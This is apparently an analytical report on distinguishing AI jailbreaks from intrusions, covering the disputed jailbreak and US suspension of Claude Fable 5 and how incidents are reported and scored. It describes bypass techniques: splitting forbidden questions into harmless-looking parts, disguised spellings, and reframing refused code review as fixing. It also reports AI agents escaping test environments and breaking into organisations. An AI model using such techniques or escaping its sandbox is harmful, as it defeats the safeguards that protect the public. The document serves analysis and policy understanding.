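Separating jailbreaks from intrusions works for a chatbot, whose output is only text that somebody may or may not use. The separation is open to a serious objection when the model is an agent, because its output can be a command that deletes a file or transfers money. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, argue that defences built for systems that only turn inputs into outputs no longer transfer cleanly once models read outside data, use tools and act. If the same sentence can get past a guardrail and open a database,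 calling one part a jailbreak and the other an intrusion may seem pointless.

The objection is strongest when a company relies on the model to control who may see what, as with the assistant that could open every employee's salary file. An employee who talks the assistant into showing a colleague's file has exceeded the company's limits on both what the assistant may say and who may see the file. This single failure is both a jailbreak and an intrusion because the guardrail is also the access rule.

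Even when an attack combines a jailbreak with an intrusion, distinguishing them shows what to fix. Someone who saw only the jailbreak might retrain the model but leave the real weakness, the assistant's broad permissions, in place.

The separation is also useful when several organisations have something to repair. Applied to the cases above, the two questions give these answers:

| Case | Permission exceeded | What the attacker reached | What failed | Who had to repair it |
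|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (demonstration only) | The owner's, over its files | User data | Copilot's handling of outside text, and its controls on outgoing data | Microsoft |
| Storm-2139 | The account holders', then Microsoft's limits on outputs | Accounts, then outputs | The secrecy of the keys, and the guardrails | Customers and Microsoft |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's limits on outputs, then the victims' | Outputs, then the victims' systems | Claude's guardrails, and the victims' defences | Anthropic and each victim |
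| Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face's | Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI's control of its test, and Hugging Face's defences | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's July disclosures | The three organisations' | The organisations' systems | Control of the tests, and the organisations' defences | Anthropic, its testing partner and the organisations |

The last column shows who has to fix the problem, even if someone else caused it. Hugging Face had to fix its systems although OpenAI's agents had attacked it.

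A chatbot's developer can often just ask whether a reply is harmful, but Siu and colleagues suggest that agents need more distinctions. An instruction to delete a file may be routine tidying or sabotage, depending on who gave it and why, so a filter that checks only the wording will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. They propose four checks: whether the instruction came from an authorised source, whether the agent is pursuing an authorised goal, whether the action serves that goal, and whether any data would go somewhere it shouldn't.

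The objection is right that calling something a jailbreak or an intrusion doesn't show how bad it was. The Discord group that got into Mythos committed an intrusion but, as far as anyone has reported, used the model to make websites. GTG-1002 began with a jailbreak and ended with intrusions into several organisations. A person usually has to act on a chatbot's answer before anyone is hurt, which leaves some time to intervene. But Zhang and colleagues note that an agent may read files, collect passwords or move money before a human reviewer can step in. The seriousness of a jailbroken agent therefore depends largely on its permissions, and the same jailbreak might be trivial at one company and disastrous at another.

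Agents also make it harder to establish which failure occurred. To tell an injection from a jailbreak, or either from an agent acting on its own, an investigator has to know which text led to the action. Siu and colleagues treat this as information an ideal defence would have, but admit that in practice people have to infer it from the workings of a neural network. Logs show what an agent read and what it then did, but an agent may read hundreds of documents before doing anything harmful, and the order of events alone doesn't prove which document caused the action.

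## How to tell from a public report what happened

Someone reading the news has much less to go on than an investigator with an agent's logs, and often starts from a headline that an AI was "hacked". Kumari points out that a successful jailbreak does not automatically mean that anyone has broken into a company or stolen its data. Five questions help to work out what did happen:

1. Who acted, and who was the victim?
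2. Did the actor have a legitimate account?
3. What did the actor obtain: a reply, a file, someone's records, or the use of a model?
4. What evidence has anyone shown?
5. What has the company confirmed, and what does its wording leave open?

An event was a jailbreak if a customer used their own account to get a reply that the developer meant to block, and an intrusion if someone got hold of files, records or a model without permission. Early reports often omit one of these details, and then it is safer to call the event unexplained than to guess from the headline.

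### Three headlines from 2026

In April, Bloomberg ran the headline "Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users". Outsiders gained use of a model, and Anthropic was the victim. The word "unauthorized" is important because every paying customer also accesses a model.

In July, Mousicos reported the break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations under the headline "OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations". OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents had broken into these organisations, but a reader in a hurry might think that someone had broken into OpenAI and Anthropic.

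The article also uses "breach" for the agents' escape from their test environments, a separate failure with a different cause at each company. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's used an internet connection left open by mistake. Mousicos places the unknown flaw in Hugging Face's systems in one passage, but in another she writes that the agents used it to get out of OpenAI's test. The second version fits OpenAI's own disclosure better. When a report mentions a flaw, it helps to check whose software had it.

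The third headline is VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The article also covers Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June, after a US government order over a jailbreak. It treats the two as one controversy, but the jailbreak that led to the order came from Amazon researchers, not Pliny. No one had broken into Anthropic in either case, and customers lost the models because of the order.

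Journalists use the same few words for very different events. For example, Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) described a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 but called the model "hackeado" (hacked).

| Word | One event | Another event |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked | Someone claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 (Infobae) | AI agents broke into Hugging Face (Mousicos) |
| Breached | AI agents broke into other organisations (Mousicos) | AI agents got out of their test environments (Mousicos) |
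| Leaked | A Discord group used Mythos without permission | Copies of LLaMA's weights spread online |

### What each kind of evidence proves

A screenshot of a forbidden answer shows at most a jailbreak, and only if the screenshot is genuine, the named model wrote the answer, and that model should have refused. It also doesn't show whether the instructions in the answer would work. A live demonstration, like the one Bloomberg's source gave of Mythos, is better evidence.

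A sample of real customer records suggests that data has leaked, but it doesn't show where the data came from. An email address and password in the sample could have come from the AI company, one of its suppliers or the customer's own computer. Investigators can compare the sample with older leaks or look for details that only one company would have held.

A model's claim to have revealed secrets is weak evidence that it did. A chatbot with no tools cannot read the server's logs or other people's chats, but if a user asks it for a confidential file, it may write something that looks like one. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Such a claim is useful only if someone checks it against a source the model could not have invented.

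Server logs are much stronger evidence because they can record which account sent a request and what data left the servers. But the company usually holds the logs and decides what to publish, and an intruder may have deleted some. Logs are most convincing when two organisations' records agree. Hugging Face described the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source, so the account does not depend on one company.

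A company that notifies a regulator or its customers commits itself to particulars, such as dates and kinds of data, and can face legal consequences if the notice is false. In its notice about Mixpanel, OpenAI listed what the stolen file did and did not contain. But a notice covers only what the company knows at the time, and investigators may find more later.

Companies choose the wording of shorter statements carefully. "We are investigating a report" confirms only that there is an investigation. "No evidence" means that a search found nothing, so its value depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its own models, for example, missed one of the four incidents. Readers can also compare a denial with the claim, item by item. When Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or users' conversations, it did not deny that Cathedral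 had read staff messages.

### The disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within 48 hours Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous but well-known jailbreaker, announced on X that the model had been "liberated". According to Infobae, Pliny runs a Discord community of more than 20,000 people who develop jailbreaks together, and has worked with OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. Time reported that Pliny began publishing techniques after several companies ignored private warnings. This record is a reason to take the claim seriously, though being first to break each new model also helps Pliny's reputation.

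Pliny described combining several AI agents, disguised spellings, and fictional or academic settings. Pliny said the most effective method was to split a forbidden question into parts that each looked harmless and then put the answers together. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* lists cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives among the topics. Pliny supported the claim with several screenshots and what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt. VPNCentral thought the most serious allegation was that the model had given guidance on exploiting low-level software flaws.

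Anthropic replied to SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which it called a longstanding limitation of nearly all large language models. Anthropic also said that its strongest protections against the worst risks are classifiers that run separately from the model, and that getting past a refusal does not switch them off. It added that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had got round the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

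The first point is plausible because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, and Infobae reports that Pliny's methods also involved a modified version of Opus 4.8. Some of the screenshots may therefore show Opus 4.8's output, though Anthropic did not say which model produced it. Only Anthropic could have checked this, using its own records.

Anthropic's reply was also a partial concession, since the spokesperson denied only a "true" jailbreak. If the model kept answering after it had refused, its refusal training had failed. That is a jailbreak in the broader sense that Anthropic itself used a few weeks later, even if the model's answers contained nothing dangerous.

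The review of recent usage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a search for dangerous content could miss someone who split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts across several conversations. Anthropic's judgement that the screenshots contained only public information is more useful because it concerns the actual outputs, though Anthropic was assessing its own product days after launch.

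Commentators interpreted much the same evidence differently. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated as fact that someone had bypassed the restriction on creating cyberattacks. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* noted that no one had independently verified either position, and attributed such disputes to different definitions of "jailbreak". Companies tend to mean a complete and reliable bypass of all the filters, while researchers often mean any method that produces restricted output, even inconsistently.

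Pliny probably did get Fable 5 to continue past some refusals, since Anthropic more or less said so. No public evidence shows that Pliny got dangerous help from it. To settle that question, an independent expert would need the full conversations, a record of which model wrote each reply, and time to compare the answers with what anyone could already look up. None of the screenshots suggested that Pliny had entered Anthropic's servers, so "hacked" was misleading even if every part of the claim was true.

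### Why a published system prompt is neither weights nor user data

The alleged system prompt contained instructions on Fable 5's personality and tone, on when to refuse, and on what happens when a classifier blocks a request. A system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and a person who has it can't use it to run the model. It can still look like a stolen internal document, and the company may have wanted to keep it private.

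The system prompt doesn't normally contain other customers' data, because the operator writes it before any particular customer arrives. Some products add details about the current user, such as a name or saved preferences, but a user who extracts those has recovered their own information. If the operator has put a password or an API key in the prompt, however, anyone who extracts it could use it to get into another system, which would be an intrusion.

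Knowing the system prompt can also help someone jailbreak a model, because they can look for wording that its rules don't cover. How much it helps depends on how much the service relies on those rules. Classifiers run separately from the prompt, so publishing the prompt does not disable them. Anthropic says it does not intend to prevent people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt.

Nobody outside Anthropic could be sure that the text Pliny published was genuine. Anthropic had not confirmed it, and VPNCentral warns that unofficial copies can be incomplete, altered, out of date or mixed with text from other products. A model may also invent a convincing system prompt. Researchers can test for this by extracting the text several times in separate conversations. If long passages match word for word, the model is less likely to have invented them, though a match with a version the company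 has published would be better evidence.

### The 20 million OpenAI logins

On 6 February 2025, a user named "emirking" on BreachForums, a marketplace for stolen data, offered more than 20 million "access codes" to OpenAI accounts. The next day, Malwarebytes' *20 million OpenAI accounts offered for sale* (2025) translated the Russian post and suggested that the codes might bypass OpenAI's authentication, which would have meant a serious failure at OpenAI. The news site i-HLS opened its report by announcing "a massive breach involving OpenAI's ChatGPT", but said further down that the claim was still under investigation. OpenAI said it had no evidence of a breach, according to TechRadar's *Hackers offer 20 million OpenAI credentials for sale*.

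The security firm KELA then compared the 30 logins in the seller's posted sample with its own collection of more than a billion records stolen by infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from infected computers. All 30 were already in that collection. KELA's *No, OpenAI Wasn't Breached* (2025) reports that they came from 14 sources and several kinds of malware, with infections dating from October 2023 to July 2024. A single theft from OpenAI's database would not normally leave that pattern. The seller's only other post on the forum had also advertised infostealer data.

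KELA concluded that most of the logins for sale were unrelated to a breach of OpenAI's systems. This is well supported for the sample but less certain for the rest. All 30 logins in the sample appeared in infostealer data, but the seller chose them and could have held back any from a different source. If the sample had been random, the same result would imply that at least about 90% of the full set came from infostealer data too.

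It isn't clear that 20 million logins existed. KELA, which sells monitoring for stolen passwords, collected just over 3 million compromised OpenAI accounts in all of 2024. The seller might have combined several years of data, counted duplicates or made up the number, and the post later disappeared. KELA's business gives it an interest in drawing attention to infostealers, but its finding rests on specific matches.

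The logins in the sample still appeared to belong to real people. KELA found that 23 of the 28 email addresses it checked were in use on other services. The intrusions were into individual users' computers and then perhaps into their accounts, where anyone who bought a working password could have read their chats. Changing their passwords would have helped these users only after they had removed the malware.

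### How the press and incident databases classify AI incidents

No published study appears to have measured how often journalists confuse jailbreaks with intrusions. The closest evidence is a study of hacking in general, Morisco's *Framing the Hacker* (2025), which examined 301 articles containing the word "hacker" from four large German publications, published each January from 2017 to 2020. The word had negative associations in 80% of the articles and positive ones in 3%, and the rest were not about computer security. Morisco names inaccurate terms as the main problem. In early 2019, for example, newspapers reported a "hacker attack" when someone had published personal data about hundreds of politicians, which Morisco classifies as doxing, the hostile publication of private details. The study measured tone, so it gives no rate for wrong terms.

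Most incident databases collect news stories, so they have some of the same problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how these databases define an incident. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so an entry doesn't confirm that the event happened as described. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm, so a jailbreak that hurt nobody could appear in the AI Incident Database but not in the OECD's collection.

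The databases also sort incidents for purposes other than telling jailbreaks from intrusions. Some categories describe the harm, such as financial loss or injury, and others describe the cause, such as a technical failure. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes because its founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same event differently. None of the schemes covers every entry. One lets editors mark a cause as "known" or "potential", which is useful when public reports are incomplete, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). At that time, editors had applied it to 188 of more than 750 incidents.

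Many of these collections rely on people to classify incidents by hand, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits because reviewers differ in knowledge and judgement. A more detailed scheme may help. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) designed one for AI security incidents and found that different people using it consistently identified similar topics. They also found that ChatGPT was of limited use for labelling incidents automatically.

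The best error rates come from a large collection of incident records. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. For *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson, who help lead that project, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories. Human reviewers then checked some of the results.

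| Category | Share of incidents filed there that belonged there |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 93% |
| Hidden context exposure, which includes leaked system prompts | 31% |
| Weaknesses in the stores of numerical data that a model searches | 13% |

About seven in ten of the incidents filed as exposed hidden context belonged elsewhere. The models tended to confuse this category with prompt injection. Lambros and Wilson explain that many real incidents involve both, because an attacker may extract the hidden instructions to write a better injection. More than a third of all incidents (2,394) fell outside the 20 categories, often because they involved other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition.

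The collection was mostly technical records of software flaws, and all 323 direct checks on the models' labels used those records. Only 342 incidents came from a database written more like journalism, and no one measured the error rate for them. The rates in the table may therefore be a poor guide to how well software, or a person, would sort newspaper reports.

Incident totals can mislead even when every case is classified correctly. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rising count can reflect more press attention or more people using AI, as well as more harm per use. Databases built from news also over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A publicised jailbreak of a famous model is likely to get an entry, while an unpublicised theft of chat logs from a small company may never appear.

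## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak in June 2026

In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 out of use for almost three weeks, although nobody had broken into the company. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing. Both products run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong guardrails, while Mythos 5 had fewer so that its users could do defensive security work.

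### From release to shutdown

A week before the launch, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. Under its voluntary scheme, developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic had told officials several times about the planned launch. A source close to the company said the government did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic itself claims it had explicit approval.

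Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and runs its models for cloud customers, found a way past Fable 5's guardrails. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that a caller at 1 p.m. on Friday gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

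At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable a message about once a minute, and it stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m.

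### Why a ban on foreign nationals stopped service for everyone

Export controls are rules about which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most of them. The bureau usually works from published lists, but a company can also be sent an "is informed" letter, as Lutnick did in this case, telling it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export.

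If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a visiting colleague from France, US law can treat this as an export to France, even if the technology never leaves the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The ban therefore covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the company could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for every customer. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking the people who logged in would not have been enough anyway, because many requests reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude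 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that a foreign employee might be using Fable indirectly through an internal tool. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Lutnick seems to have wanted a complete shutdown. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

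Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this, partly because using a model is so different from having its weights. Giving the weights to a foreigner is probably an export, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A Fable user receives only the model's replies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law did not cover it.

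The department could argue that distillation blurs this difference, because it requires only a model's replies. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, a chat should not count as a deemed export just because its replies could be used for distillation. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

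### The negotiations and the return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, including Nicholas Carlini, who had led the work on recovering a model's last layer through ordinary queries. The US official who spoke to Axios said the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. But the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged the first changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more.

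On 26 June, Lutnick ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote in the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that the talks had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

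Mythos 5, the model with fewer guardrails, came back first. The government could name the organisations allowed to use it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5, whose safety depended on its guardrails.

### What the researchers obtained

Amazon would not discuss its report, so most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws. Anthropic showed her the report, and she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her.

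In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

Anthropic says the technique got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Such code may be similar to a script for testing a fix, though it sounds more threatening, because a tester often has to trigger the flaw in the unrepaired program to check that a repair works.

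This seems to have been a guardrail bypass, since Fable refused the plain request and then did much of the same work when the researchers asked differently. Moussouris denies that it was one. Anthropic accepts that its safeguards were supposed to block the behaviour, but says it falls within the safety margin.

If Anthropic's test results are right, the jailbreak would have given an attacker almost no new capability. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including three older versions of Opus and Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. However, these results come only from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting Fable 5 back on sale.

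Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook who was then at the AI security start-up Corridor, organised an open letter from security experts that made a similar claim about other models. The letter is weaker support than it appears because, according to Moussouris, the signatories had not read Amazon's report.

Stamos told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Amazon's researchers got individual flaws and pieces of demonstration code from Fable. He said Mythos is unusual because it can search an enormous program for hours, find many flaws and combine them into a working attack. As far as Stamos knew, Amazon did not claim to have got Fable to do that.

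Anthropic is also the only source for the claim that its new classifier stops the technique over 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the company says, the answers may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If so, the classifier would deny an attacker very little. It might still be useful if a refined version of the technique could have given an attacker access to Fable's stronger abilities.

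Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published this conclusion itself. Anthropic does not mention that, according to a US official, CAISI rejected the company's first changes. The two accounts are compatible, because a safeguard can be stronger than any competitor's and still fall short of what a government wants for a model with exceptional hacking ability.

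### The government's case

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and previously the administration's AI chief, defended the directive on X on 13 June. His post, which thezvi quotes, was based on conversations with people inside and outside government. Sacks argued that Fable was simply Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, people who should not have access to Mythos could use it. He said Anthropic had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon in need of regulation, and he could not see how the company could then call a bypass minor.

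This argument is one answer to the comparison with GPT-5.5. Someone who bypasses GPT-5.5's guardrails can obtain only what GPT-5.5 can do. The same technique on Fable might produce routine work at first and, after refinement, something no other public model could produce. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set.

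There was some reason to expect better jailbreaks. According to thezvi, Fable's safety documentation recorded that the UK AI Security Institute had demonstrated a substantial jailbreak and was making progress towards a universal one. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but that someone probably would eventually.

Officials also deny that they acted on Amazon's word alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. The government does not seem to have released any results, so outsiders cannot tell whether its testers extracted more from Fable than Amazon did.

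The White House was also worried about who could use Mythos. It told Axios it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access without needing the threat. Semafor reported that suspicion of Chinese access also contributed to the June directive, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

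This second worry would explain parts of the directive that the jailbreak does not. The organisations using Mythos 5 already had permission to use its hacking abilities, so a way around Fable's guardrails was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. Even if Anthropic had been able to apply a rule based on nationality, the rule would have left American criminals free to use the jailbreak.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the company refused to help. Sacks said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours and that the export controls were a last resort. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused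 to resolve the issue. The two sides may have understood the request differently. As thezvi points out, Anthropic could block one technique in a few days, but no developer could promise that nobody would ever find another.

### The case against the suspension

Anthropic complied with the order but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all of them would stop almost every new release. The company did not deny that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted them to do so under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

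Stamos made the same point by comparing the suspension to the grounding of an aircraft. When the US aviation regulator grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must do to get the plane flying again. Anthropic received a letter with no reasons and had no written standard to meet. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks export controls on AI models may sometimes be justified, also called for clear rules, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

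The security experts mainly argued that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers. Stamos accepts that Mythos is probably the best model for finding flaws, but he says that ordinary commercial models overtook human experts at this in 2025, and that attackers could keep using those models or Chinese ones. Companies trying to repair their software lost the most capable public model. Moussouris added that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that no developer could remove a model's ability to do this without making it worse at defence.

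She was partly right, because the classifier that blocks the reported technique also interrupts ordinary programming. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and must put up with these interruptions.

Some critics suspected the jailbreak was a pretext for the suspension. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without limits on its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Stamos thought the administration had either overreacted to something it didn't fully understand or been looking for an excuse to punish a company it disliked. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and the critics have produced no direct evidence of one.

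The shutdown also made foreign governments and businesses wonder how far they could rely on American models. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, described it as a wake-up call for countries that depend on others for their technology. Stamos said it was lucky that Fable had been available for only a few days, because few companies had built important systems on it. He expected that withdrawing an established model such as Opus 4.8 would have caused serious failures around the world.

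### What the absence of a theft changed

Amazon's researchers had received replies from a model on someone else's servers. Nothing suggests that they obtained its weights or any customer's data. When Anthropic disabled Fable that night, the technique stopped working for everyone who knew it, even if Anthropic didn't know who they were. People still had the answers they had already received, but they couldn't get new ones. If someone had stolen the weights instead, Lutnick's letter would have cut off Anthropic's customers but left the thief with a working copy.

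This strengthens the government's claim to emergency powers. An order to cut off a hosted model works quickly and is easy to reverse. Officials who don't yet know how far a jailbreak extends can stop the service, investigate, and restore it if the danger turns out to be small. A shutdown also doesn't rely on the classifiers, which had just failed.

But Anthropic's control over the servers also allowed remedies smaller than a shutdown. Anthropic could train a new classifier, suspend accounts that used the technique, and search 30 days of stored conversations for other people who had tried it. It could also have sent nearly all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model for a while, as it was already doing with biology requests. A few days into the suspension, Stamos advised officials to treat Anthropic's early changes to the classifier as a victory and lift the controls.

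Which of these remedies was better depends on what attackers could have obtained with the technique before it was fixed. If Anthropic's tests are right, they could have obtained almost nothing that they couldn't get elsewhere, and a new classifier would have been enough. If the government found that the technique gave attackers more than that, a complete stop for a few days was reasonable. The public evidence seems to favour the new classifier, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. It is even harder to see why the jailbreak required cutting off authorised organisations from Mythos 5 for two weeks.

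### Anthropic's commitments and the directive as a precedent

When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the government, some of them continuing work it was already doing:

- It will give designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The agencies can test the guardrails as well as the model before a broad release, with Anthropic staff assigned to help them.
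- When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send the government its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It will create teams to work on shared research priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and testing.

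Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its published commitments contain no deadlines or penalties, and it did not say how long before a release the agencies would get access. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios, but does not explain what this involves.

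By mid-July 2026, no second directive of this kind against an AI developer had become public. That is only weak evidence that the government had not issued one, because "is informed" letters are confidential. The lawsuit might have tested whether Lutnick's order was lawful, but he lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, leaving little for a court to stop.

The directive may influence developers even if the government never repeats it. One person familiar with the events told Axios that it was in practice a licensing system, because companies would not want to cross the White House. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer, which it does not name, announced that it would first release new models to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The developer called the arrangement a short-term step. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI's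 GPT-5.6 models went through a government preview before their wider release in July.

At the House hearing in July, Democratic congressman Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to take part in the voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part.

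## How jailbreaks and software flaws are reported, scored and fixed

Anthropic and the White House had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was when they argued over Fable 5 in June 2026. Software flaws have had such a scale for about twenty years, along with an established process for reporting them. Several groups are now trying to develop both for jailbreaks, but only parts of the software process apply.

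### The route for a software flaw

Log4Shell, the flaw Anthropic uses to illustrate capability gain, went through the usual steps, though not smoothly. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the free logging tool Log4j, that an attacker could take over a server by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. A private report gives programmers time to write a patch, a corrected version of the software, before criminals learn of the flaw.

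The flaw received a number in the CVE catalogue, CVE-2021-44228, and a CVSS severity score of 10.0, the maximum. Approved organisations, often the software's own maker, assign CVE numbers so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to.

Normally the person who finds a software flaw keeps it private for an agreed period, often 90 days, and the maker publishes the flaw together with the patch. Details of Log4Shell spread before most users could install a patch, and Apache's first patch was incomplete. A later version removed the faulty feature, which closed that route into every server whose owner installed the update.

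### Why CVSS can give a dangerous jailbreak zero

A CVSS score depends on how far a flaw damages a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, the scorer rates each loss as none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56), and combines them:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

The scorer then adds as many as 3.9 points for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and rounds the total up to one decimal place. (The formula is slightly different if the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.) For example, the US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, a score of 7.5, made up of 3.6 points for a high loss of confidentiality and 3.9 for ease of exploitation. If the impact is zero, the score is 0.0, however easy the attack.

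A jailbreak of an ordinary chatbot does not harm the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so on a plain reading its CVSS score is 0.0, whether the chatbot wrote a rude poem or a method for making a nerve agent. The formula has no term for harm to people outside the system, such as those a nerve agent might kill.

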